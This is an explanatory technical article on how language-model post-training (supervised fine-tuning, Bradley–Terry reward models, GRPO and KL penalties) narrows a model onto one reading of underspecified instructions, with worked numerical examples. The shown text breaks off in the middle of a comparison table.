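# Training language models on underspecified instructions that admit several legitimate readings

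## What an underspecified instruction is, and how post-training treats it

An underspecified instruction leaves open something that matters to the answer, so more than one reading fits it. A reading is an interpretation that a reasonable user could have meant, and two readings differ if they call for different answers. Language models often receive such instructions because people tend to write to ChatGPT or Claude as they would to a colleague, leaving out whatever a colleague would already know.

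If a user of a film database types "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) shows how small the difference between the two readings is when a model turns the request into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. If the budget applies to both genres, the condition is `(genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20`. Without the brackets, the query returns every horror film in the database, regardless of budget, plus the thrillers with a budget of 20 million. Both queries run without an error, so a user who skims a long list of titles may well not notice which reading the model chose.

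Programming instructions can also be underspecified. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) discusses an exercise from MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with tests attached. The exercise asks for a function that returns the maximum value in a list of integers, decimals and strings. Given 7, 7.5 and "pear", a programmer could defend returning 7 (the largest integer), 7.5 (the largest number) or "pear" (the last string in alphabetical order). The tests show that the exercise's author wanted the largest integer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a function for the largest number on every attempt, and this consistency is common among coding models.

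### Kinds of underspecification

Richter and Papadakis sort defective task descriptions into ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory ones. The film request is ambiguous because its grammar allows two structures, although nothing is missing from the sentence. An incomplete description omits a requirement, as when someone asks for the cheapest flight from Los Angeles to Tokyo and gives no date. A contradictory description contains requirements that cannot all be met, such as "sort in ascending order, largest first", so whoever carries it out has to decide which one to drop. The categories can overlap. Richter and Papadakis count the maximum-value exercise as ambiguous, but one could equally call it incomplete because it doesn't say what to do with strings.

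For questions, as opposed to programming tasks, Huang (2025), in *Who won the last elections?*, offers a finer division:

- a missing component ("what's the capital?", with no country named)
- an unclear reference ("the Giants", who play football in one city and baseball in another)
- an open perspective or level of detail (did a war break out when politicians declared it or when the shooting started?)
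- an open standard or preference (the "best" smartwatches)

Huang's definition adds that choosing one reading takes outside knowledge that the model typically lacks. Whether an instruction is underspecified therefore depends partly on who is speaking and who is listening. Two Italians would understand "When did we become a unified country?" to be about Italy, but Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, answered it for the United States.

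Leaving details out of an instruction is usually sensible because the listener can fill them in. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested this with a block-building game in which an instruction such as "stack 3 blocks" sometimes omits the colour or the number. The natural inference is that the missing detail matches the last structure. With a cooperative speaker, who drops a detail only when context supplies it, GPT 5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro drew that inference in 89% to 98% of cases. A second, careless speaker's instructions were no vaguer, but the listener could trust the context less because this speaker dropped details even where the natural guess was wrong. With that speaker, the inference failed on 8 of the 12 underspecified instructions.

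Any count of underspecified instructions depends on a judgement about which readings are reasonable, because almost any sentence has a second reading for someone who looks hard enough. One dataset that Huang uses counts "When did the apple tv 4k come out?" as having two answers, because Apple announced the device on 12 September 2017 and released it ten days later. Huang asked twelve models to tell underspecified questions from fully specified ones. On this dataset they performed at about chance, while the better models scored roughly 70% on three others. Huang suspects that the dataset's annotators, whose job was to find every plausible answer, made finer distinctions than other people do.

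In nearly all of these cases the user meant something in particular. Richter and Papadakis put it formally: the description *d* admits a set of feasible programs, I(*d*) = {P₁, P₂, …}, and the intended program P\* is one of them. The text does not reveal which, but the user could. (Contradictions are a partial exception, since a user who has asked for the impossible may have to think again.)

People can disagree about how to answer a question because their values differ, even when its wording is clear. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the prompt "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" One response listed some ways, the other said that physical discipline is not acceptable, and human judges disagreed about which was better. Asking the user what they meant would only produce the same question again, and no further fact about the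 prompt would settle the dispute. The smartwatch question falls somewhere between unclear wording and a conflict of values, because the user's own taste settles it. A clarifying question can therefore help when the meaning is unclear, but it cannot resolve a disagreement over values.

### Four things a model can do

Given the film request, a model can make a silent choice, running one of the two queries and showing the result without telling the user that there was another reading. It can run one query and add that it applied the budget to both genres. It can run both and label the two lists. Or it can ask which one the user wants before running either.

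None of these is right every time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives examples in which the best response differs. If a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant another one. OpenAI marks it as a mistake to only ask which Rochester the user means. If a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, the assistant should ask which of three teams they mean, unless it remembers that this user follows San Francisco. Here OpenAI marks guessing without explanation as the mistake, probably because no one team is the obvious default. If a developer wants Python code translated into JavaScript and only code in reply, OpenAI's preferred response is to assume a particular runtime environment and state that assumption in a comment on the first line,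 rather than ask.

The general rule in that version was that the model should attempt the task and mention what information would improve the answer, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task was too unclear. OpenAI has since replaced the document. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, lists faithfulness to human intent among five underlying values. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the new guidance on ambiguous requests in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*: the model should cover every possibility where it can and ask for clarification where it needs to.

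A system can also combine the four responses. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads the specification of a data analysis and flags the statements that could lead to different code. For each statement, the model presents the conventional interpretation, if there is one, and an equally plausible alternative, and the user picks one.

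### A running example

Suppose that 70% of the people who send the film request mean the budget to cover both genres (sense A), 30% mean it to cover only the thrillers (sense B), and nothing in the prompt or earlier conversation distinguishes the two groups. These figures are invented, and the film request stands in for any prompt that divides its users this way.

Loss of variety and silent choice are easy to confuse, but the first is a property of many responses taken together, while the second happens to one user in one conversation. A model that answers in sense A seven times out of ten and in sense B the other three, without ever mentioning that it had a choice, gives varied outputs but still makes a silent choice for every user. A model that always applies the budget to both genres and says so in a closing line has no variety in its outputs, but the 30% of users who meant something else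 can see its choice and correct it with a single sentence.

### The post-training pipeline

A model fresh from pretraining continues text. It has no particular tendency to answer a question, and it might just as well follow one with more questions. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn this text predictor into an assistant. The details vary between companies, but the main stages are supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning, and sense B can drop out at any of them. (It may also be faint from the start, if pretraining text mostly uses such phrases in sense A.)

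In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example prompts with good responses, written by people or by other models, and train the model to make those responses more probable. The model learns to match how often each kind of response appears, so if a hundred people each answered the film request according to their own reading, its answers would split roughly 70/30 between the two readings. But a prompt usually comes with one response, so the data contains only one writer's reading of it. Huang points out that fine-tuning may also penalise a model for plausible answers that no annotator wrote. If the example responses always answer straight away, the model gets no examples of asking for clarification or listing the readings, even if the writers would have approved of either.

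Judging responses is quicker than writing good ones, so developers show annotators a prompt with two responses and record which one they prefer. They then train a reward model on many such comparisons to predict how good a response is, usually as a single number. The annotator usually didn't write the prompt and has to guess what its writer wanted. One prompt in Zhang and colleagues' data is "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response gave a speech in character about being robust and scalable, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both readings are reasonable, but an annotator who thinks of only one will judge the other response to be bad. Zhang and colleagues traced 20% of the disagreements they sampled in one dataset, and 22% in another, to underspecified prompts. Disagreements over length were about twice as common.

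The annotator's reason is lost at this step. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) explains that the reward model receives one signal per comparison, with no breakdown of the considerations behind it. "B misreads the request" and "B is badly written" are therefore recorded in the same way. In the running example, a response in sense B can get a low score although it is exactly what 30% of users want. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models tend to pick a clear winner even where annotators split. Sense B can also be lost earlier, when both responses in the pair take the request in sense A and the comparison contains no information about B.

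**Reinforcement learning.** At this stage the model, now called the policy, writes its own responses. A program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. On open-ended requests the score comes from the reward model. On tasks with checkable answers it comes from a test, such as running the code or comparing the result of an SQL query with a stored result. Tests are more objective about many errors, but they are stricter than any annotator about readings, because whoever wrote the test fixed the reading in advance. A function that returns 7.5 for the mixed list fails a test that expects 7, however good the case for 7.5. Developers can write a test that accepts several readings, or rewards covering them, but only if someone has noticed that those readings exist.

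A widely used method for this stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and GRPO credits each response according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. Suppose seven of ten responses use sense A and three use sense B, and the test gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. The average is 0.7, so each A response gets +0.3 and becomes more probable, while each B response gets −0.7 and becomes less probable. The usual version of GRPO then divides these figures by the spread of scores within the group, so the size of the gap between rewards hardly matters. If nothing else separates the responses, a reward of 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B pushes the policy about as hard as 1 and 0.

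After enough rounds, all ten responses use sense A. Every score then equals the average, so every credit is zero and the prompt provides no further training signal. DAPO, the variant of GRPO that Saparina and Lapata use, filters out such prompts to save effort. Once sense B is too rare to appear in a group, the scores for this prompt cannot bring it back. A test that accepted both senses would also give every response the same score, so it would neither put pressure on B nor protect it from pressure elsewhere in training.

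A policy trained only to maximize a score tends to drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often add a **KL penalty**, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. A coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. Some recipes for checkable tasks omit the penalty.

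In the running example, the penalty for dropping the minority reading is small. If the reference model splits 70/30 between A and B and the policy moves to A every time, the divergence is ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36, which β then multiplies. Moving to B every time would give a larger divergence of ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2. With a small β, the penalty for always choosing A is close to zero. The penalty also preserves only the proportions the reference model already has. If fine-tuning left that model answering in sense A 99 times out of 100, the penalty holds the policy close to that split and would increase if the policy moved back towards 70/30.

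## How disagreement between annotators becomes one score

Developers usually turn annotators' pairwise comparisons into a score for each response with the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response *y* has a score r(*y*), and that the chance of an annotator preferring *a* to *b* depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = exp(r(*a*)) / (exp(r(*a*)) + exp(r(*b*))) = σ(r(*a*) − r(*b*)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

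Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the annotators' choices.

Under this model, a split vote can only mean that the responses are close in quality and annotators judge with some noise. Suppose the annotators of the film request divide as its users do, and each prefers the response that matches their own reading. Then 70% choose the response in sense A, and the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A slight difference in writing quality could produce the same gap. In that case, always giving the better-written response would do users almost no harm, whereas always answering the film request in sense A would give 30% of them the wrong films.

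### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Its examples include the annotator's identity and the criterion they applied. An annotator's reading of the instruction also fits the definition.

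With hidden context, ordinary preference learning provably rewards response *a* more than response *b* exactly when *a* has the higher **Borda count**, a score used in voting. With three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. Dividing a candidate's average points by the number of rivals gives the chance that a random voter prefers it to a random rival.

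The proof is short, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a clean version. At the best fit, no small change to any one score can improve the result. Setting the derivative of the training loss to zero gives, for every response *y*:

average over rivals *z* of σ(r(*y*) − r(*z*)) = average over rivals *z* of P(*y* preferred to *z*)

The left side is the win rate the scores predict for *y*, and the right side is its actual win rate, which is its Borda count. The left side rises with r(*y*), so the response with the higher win rate must have the higher score.

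The resulting order can go against a majority. Take a version of the film request whose annotators split 60/40 between the two senses, with three candidate responses:

- A applies the budget to both genres
- B applies it only to the thrillers, and says so
- C applies it only to the thrillers, without comment

The 60% of annotators who read the request in sense A rank the three responses A, B, C. They place B above C because a wrong guess is easier to correct when the response is marked as a guess. The 40% who read it in sense B rank them B, C, A. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, response A averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, B averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, and C averages 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. B gets the highest score although 60% of annotators prefer A to B.

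In this case, solving the equations gives B a reward about 0.31 above A's and C a reward about 1.24 below A's. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do. B scores high because everyone prefers it to C, and a single scale cannot represent that B beats C unanimously and still loses to A. With the original 70/30 split, A would lead by 1.4 points to 1.3.

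### How far the theorem applies

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, pairs of responses drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly.

Halpern and colleagues drop the assumption that pairs are drawn uniformly. The Borda count then measures how often a response beats a rival drawn from the distribution that produced the candidates, so the ranking depends on that distribution. In the 60/40 example, A overtakes B once responses like C make up less than a fifth of the candidates, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed. Candidates normally come from a language model, which may word the same answer many ways, and Halpern and colleagues warn that each near-duplicate can shift the scores of the other candidates.

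Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before fitting. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A now comes first, because it beats both B and C. But the data no longer shows that 40% of annotators ranked A last, and because all three results look unanimous, the comparisons don't limit how far apart the scores can drift. Developers can avoid this by training on the share of annotators who chose each response, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does for four datasets with several annotators per pair.

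According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues showed that training on human feedback does respect pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison, and Hollender and Kraiczy found a reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss that enforces the same property. But a reward model with limited flexibility can do worse than Borda. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a construction with six candidates and a reward restricted to a linear function of their features. Every voter prefers one candidate to a nearly identical one, yet the best-fitting reward ranks the two in the opposite order. Neural reward models are far more flexible, but they also have to score similar texts similarly.

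### When the ranking departs from average utility

One natural standard for a reward is average utility, which is a response's value averaged over all users. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that preference learning ranks responses the same way as average utility if hidden context acts like noise that shifts each response's value independently, with every shift drawn from the same distribution. Different readings of a request don't meet this condition, because someone who reads it in sense B values every answer to sense A less.

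Their example is a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. Information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, slightly annoys the majority but matters enormously to everyone else. Including it has high average utility, but most comparisons favour answers without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

The same thing can happen with the film request. Suppose the split is still 70/30 and a third response runs both queries and labels the two lists. Users value the right list alone at 1, the wrong list at 0 and the labelled pair at 0.9, since scrolling past a second list is a small nuisance. The labelled pair has an average utility of 0.9, against 0.7 for a silent answer in sense A. But the silent answer in sense A gets the higher reward, because 70% of annotators prefer it to the labelled pair, if only slightly, and each of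 the two beats a silent answer in sense B by the same 70%. The figures are invented, but the order of the rewards is the same for any value between 0 and 1 that users put on the labelled pair, because a comparison records only which response won, not by how much.

This is in tension with the usual description of Borda, repeated by Halpern and colleagues, as a rule that favours broadly acceptable compromises over responses with narrower support. Compromises do win when no reading has a majority. Suppose three readings split annotators 40/30/30, and everyone ranks a response covering all three just below the one that matches their own reading. The covering response then averages 2 points out of 3, and the best single-reading response averages 1.5. With only two readings, one always has at least half the annotators, so the covering response can tie but never win.

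Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a formula that explains the difference. The Borda count of a response is the average, over annotators, of its percentile among all the responses as that annotator would rate them. A strong feeling therefore counts only through the response's place in the order. They note that this isn't always a defect, since a rule that gave full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. And no better algorithm can get around it entirely: they prove that comparisons alone, however many there are, do not always contain enough information to recover the order of average utilities. (They propose learning a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number, which at least shows where hidden context is at work.)

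This scoring also lets annotators gain by misreporting their preferences. In the 60/40 example, if those who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, A would win with 1.2 points to C's 1.0 and B's 0.8. Paid annotators probably have little reason to try this, but users who rate a product's answers might.

Hidden context also affects reward models trained on real data. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others, but a reward model trained on the mixture is not given the criterion used for each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer in 52% of cases, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness data and 25% for one trained on both.

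### Typicality bias

Annotators may also lean in the same direction for reasons unrelated to what the user wanted. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that feels familiar, and they call this typicality bias. They cite psychological findings that people come to like what they have often met, and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They model the reward for response *y* to prompt *x* as:

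r(*x*, *y*) = r_true(*x*, *y*) + α log π_ref(*y* | *x*) + noise

Here r_true is the response's real usefulness, and π_ref is the probability that a pretrained model gives to the text, used to measure how typical it is. If α is above zero, typical text earns extra reward.

The estimate of α comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It is based on 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tests whether the more probable response also got the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to, with α estimated at 0.57 when probability was measured with one pretrained model (Llama 3.1 405B) and 0.65 with another (GLM 4.5). Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in typicality to one above it raised a response's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to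 19 percentage points, or roughly from 41% to 59%.

In four other datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the pretrained model. These datasets mostly lack separate correctness ratings, and in one of them, UltraFeedback, the annotator was GPT-4 rather than a person.

Two equally correct responses can still differ in quality, which is the main reason for caution about the size of the effect. The more probable response may also be clearer or better organised, and annotators would then be right to prefer it. The test also covers responses in general and doesn't separate them by reading. If people usually mean sense A, an answer in sense B may well be less typical text and lose some reward for that reason too, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues did not measure this.

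Language models now do much of the judging, so models trained towards typical text could go on to reward it, reinforcing the bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found little sign of this in two families of 7-billion-parameter models. They had the model from each training stage of one family judge 200 pairs of short stories written by the other family. When they asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by even one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, they could not rule out an increase of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to the stories' length and order.

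Reward models may also favor a narrower kind of familiarity, the style of particular model families. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that their scores correlate with how closely a response matches the style of families such as Llama and Qwen, whose outputs are common in preference data. More annotation would not remove typicality bias or the Borda ranking. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, observe that such mechanisms persist as preference data grows, because they are part of the training target and even a perfect fit would reproduce them.

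### Why annotators disagree

How much this matters for underspecified instructions depends on how often annotators split because they read the instruction differently. The best evidence is still *Diverging Preferences*, in which Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets that keep each annotator's judgement. Leaving aside pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers drew up a list of causes from 100 disagreements in each dataset, and three of the researchers then labelled another 50 disagreements from each. A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

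| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Differences between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Different readings contributed to disagreement on an estimated 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2. These figures are rough because the samples were small. They probably also undercount underspecified prompts, since annotators have no competing readings to choose between when both responses happen to take the same one.

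Forced choices also hide cases where an annotator would have accepted both responses. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The answer is 1957 if the question means the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if it means the formation of Malaysia. They had 20 Malaysian participants mark each of three responses per prompt as acceptable or not, with three participants assigned to each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by a majority, so keeping only one would have discarded another that most participants accepted.

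That percentage is weaker evidence of distinct interpretations than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses approved by a majority. The study does show that people often find more than one answer acceptable when the format lets them say so.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations reflect stable preferences, some reflect preferences that people construct on the spot, and some reflect no preference, and that the field has no tools yet for telling these apart. If that is right, part of any split vote is noise, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

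In theory, a reward model trained on every annotator's vote should at least score two responses closer together when annotators are divided over them than when they agree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between scores identifies the pairs on which annotators significantly disagreed, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Training on all the individual votes instead of the majority vote made little difference. Detection probably fails because, in practice, each response appears only a few times in training, so the model has to predict the split from the text, and a single score can't separately represent how much people will disagree.

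Language models acting as judges were no better at recognising pairs of responses that annotators disagreed about. On MultiPref, a judge given one widely used prompt picked a winner in 73% of the pairs where annotators agreed and 74% of those where they disagreed. Such judges also scored clarifying questions lower than answers that covered several readings.

Developers often remove disagreement from the data before training a reward model. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to obtain the full annotations for their study. Such filtering has a practical reason. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports that models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. Specifying in advance what each comparison should reward helped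 avoid the conflict. For an underspecified prompt, however, this specification can fix one reading before any annotator votes.

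## Why maximising one score concentrates a model on one reading

Even when a reward model scores sense A of the film request only slightly above sense B, training can remove B from the policy's responses almost entirely. One reason is that the best possible policy under the objective often heavily favours one reading. The way training updates the policy can also narrow it, even when both readings score the same.

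### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximizes

(average of R(*y*) over π's responses) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where R(*y*) is the reward for response *y* and π_ref is the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what the policy would look like if training solved this problem perfectly. Writing out the divergence and taking out a factor of −β turns the objective into

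−β × (average over π's responses of log π(*y*) − log[π_ref(*y*) exp(R(*y*)/β)])

Dividing the product in square brackets by its sum over all responses, Z, gives a probability distribution:

π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(R(*y*)/β) / Z

The objective is then −β × KL(π ‖ π\*) + β log Z. The last term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\* itself. For any two responses *a* and *b*, Z cancels:

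π\*(*a*) / π\*(*b*) = (π_ref(*a*) / π_ref(*b*)) × exp((R(*a*) − R(*b*)) / β)

Suppose the reference model gives two readings equally often, and they score 1.0 and 0.9. If the KL penalty has weight β = 0.05, the best policy uses the first reading e², or about 7.4, times as often as the second, which is 88% of the time against 12%. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the ratio is e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³, so no user would ever see the second reading.

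If annotators split 70/30 in favour of sense A, the Bradley–Terry scores of the two senses differ by about 0.85. When the reference model is evenly divided and β = 1, the same formula gives a best policy that reproduces the 70/30 split exactly. A smaller β raises the odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1 they become (7/3)¹⁰, so only about one response in 4,800 uses sense B, even though the reward model recorded the annotators' disagreement accurately.

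*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the same optimal policy gives every response some probability if the reference model does, and infers that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof rules out a probability of exactly zero, but one chance in 10⁴³ is no different from zero in practice.

Some developers set a target for the divergence instead of fixing β, and let a controller raise or lower β to stay near it. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work that applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models did this. One version of PPO, a 2017 reinforcement learning algorithm, had already doubled or halved β to stay near a target. A target doesn't protect sense B either, because with a 70/30 reference model, the trained model can drop B altogether without exceeding any target above 0.36.

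### Equal scores preserve an existing imbalance

If a test accepts both readings, the exponential in the ratio equals 1, so the policy keeps the reference model's proportions. A 90/10 split stays 90/10 at every β. Lowering β lets the policy move further from the reference model, but moving towards the rarer reading earns no extra reward.

The rarer reading would need a higher score to become as likely as the more common one. The gap required is β × ln 9, which is 0.11 at β = 0.05 and only 0.002 at β = 0.001. With a very weak penalty, a tiny error in the reward model could therefore determine which reading the model favours.

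GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-score case by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to output a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. Across several β values and random seeds, the model ended up giving a single answer in all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty. In most runs that answer was 1, which the model had already favoured before training.

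The runs collapsed more than the formula predicts. With equal rewards, the best policy keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s. No run should have ended on 2s alone, and runs should have ended on 1s alone only if the model hardly ever answered 2 before training. The training process must have narrowed these policies beyond their optimum.

### How frequent answers gain on rare ones

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They simplify the policy to a choice among a fixed set of outcomes. Each outcome has an adjustable number, its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Training moves the logits in whatever direction raises the average reward fastest, with no KL penalty. Each logit then changes at the rate *p* × *a*, where *p* is the outcome's current probability and *a* is its advantage,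 meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. For two outcomes *i* and *j*:

d/dt log(*p*ᵢ / *p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

The probabilities appear on the right because an outcome that the policy samples more often contributes to more of the updates.

Suppose the policy answers the film request in sense A with probability 0.5, in sense B with probability 0.3, and with a wrong query with probability 0.2. The test accepts both senses, so the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and the average reward is 0.8. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, but A's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and B's at only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The wrong query's logit falls at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The log-ratio of A's probability to B's therefore grows at a rate of 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, although both answers earn the same reward.

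When correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, a correct answer's advantage equals the total probability of wrong answers. If the policy gives the two correct senses probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, wrong answers have the remaining 0.2, so the drift between the senses is (0.5 − 0.3) × 0.2. This drift shrinks toward zero as the policy stops making mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and say the ratio grows exponentially, but their equation supports neither claim without qualification.

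Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive matching equations for GRPO, which make it possible to follow the example further. GRPO's division by the spread of scores changes the speed but not the path:

| Probability of a wrong answer | Split between A and B among correct answers |
|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 62.5 / 37.5 |
| 1% | 79 / 21 |
| 0.1% | 90 / 10 |
| 0.01% | 97 / 3 |

Sense B vanishes if training continues forever, but a developer who stops at a 1% error rate still has a policy that uses it in about a fifth of correct answers. Late in training, the ratio grows as a power of training time, not exponentially. The effect also depends on how many mistakes there are to remove. A capable model rarely writes a film query that fits neither sense, so the effect would be small there.

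The concentration also depends on the update rule, not only on the objective. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a policy which always answers in sense A, one which always answers in sense B and any mixture of the two all earn the maximum reward, so the objective doesn't favour any of them. Rad and colleagues note that under the natural gradient, a different update rule, the extra factor of *p* disappears. The log-ratio then changes at the rate *a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ, which is zero for two correct answers. This contradicts Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse happens whatever the optimization algorithm. A real language model follows neither idealized rule exactly, since an update on one prompt also shifts its answers to others.

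Chance can narrow the policy even without systematic drift. If A and B are equally likely, one will still usually turn up more often in a given group of samples. Lochab and colleagues started a toy policy with equal probabilities on three correct outputs. GRPO amplified whichever output happened to be ahead, and the policy ended up concentrated on an arbitrary one. Rad and colleagues compare the effect to genetic drift, in which a gene variant can take over a small population by luck, and calculate that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size. Rare readings are also easy to miss. A reading with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight.

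Sinha and colleagues' use of "inevitable" is better supported if it refers to unlimited training with no penalty. Dang, Baek and colleagues analyse a similar toy problem, with several correct answers and one wrong one, in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025). They prove that, without a KL penalty and with small enough steps, both GRPO and the simpler method REINFORCE converge to a single correct answer with probability 1. The theorem doesn't cover how long this takes.

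### Whether the KL penalty makes a difference

Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, which breaks a condition of Sinha and colleagues' equation. They write that the equation holds regardless of KL regularization, "as long as the objective remains expected return". The penalty adds its own term to each update, and the combined updates balance at π\*, which keeps both readings. Dang and colleagues likewise prove for REINFORCE that if training with the penalty converges, the correct answers have the same relative shares as at the start. In the example, the split returns to 62.5/37.5.

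How much the penalty helps depends on β. At the point in the table where the error rate is 1% and the split is 79/21, the log-ratio of A to B is growing at about 0.0057. With the starting policy as the reference, a penalty with β = 0.05 pushes the log-ratio back down at about 0.014, enough to reverse the growth. With β = 0.001, the penalty pushes it down at only about 0.0003, a twentieth of the growth rate, so the policy keeps concentrating on A until errors are much rarer.

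GRPO divides by the spread of scores, which is about 0.1 at this error rate. This makes the drift ten times as strong but leaves the penalty unchanged, so even β = 0.05 would be too weak at this point. Developers also estimate the penalty from the policy's own samples, so once sense B stops appearing in them, the estimated penalty does very little to restore it.

So Sinha and colleagues are wrong about where training with a penalty would eventually settle, but closer to right about what a weak penalty does in a limited run. The collapse in the experiment with 1s and 2s fits this account, but GX-Chen and colleagues did not measure how much of it came from drift rather than chance.

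### The choice of divergence

The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the policy's own responses. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, so it grows without limit if the policy stops giving an answer that the reference model gives. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) blame GRPO's loss of variety on reverse KL, which they say reinforces the first successful answer the policy finds.

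GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued, some months earlier, that such intuitions about the two divergences don't carry over to a penalty added to a reward. With forward KL, the best policy is β π_ref(*y*) / (Λ − R(*y*)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the earlier example, with an evenly divided reference model and scores of 1.0 and 0.9, the two formulas give these shares for the lower-scoring reading:

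| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
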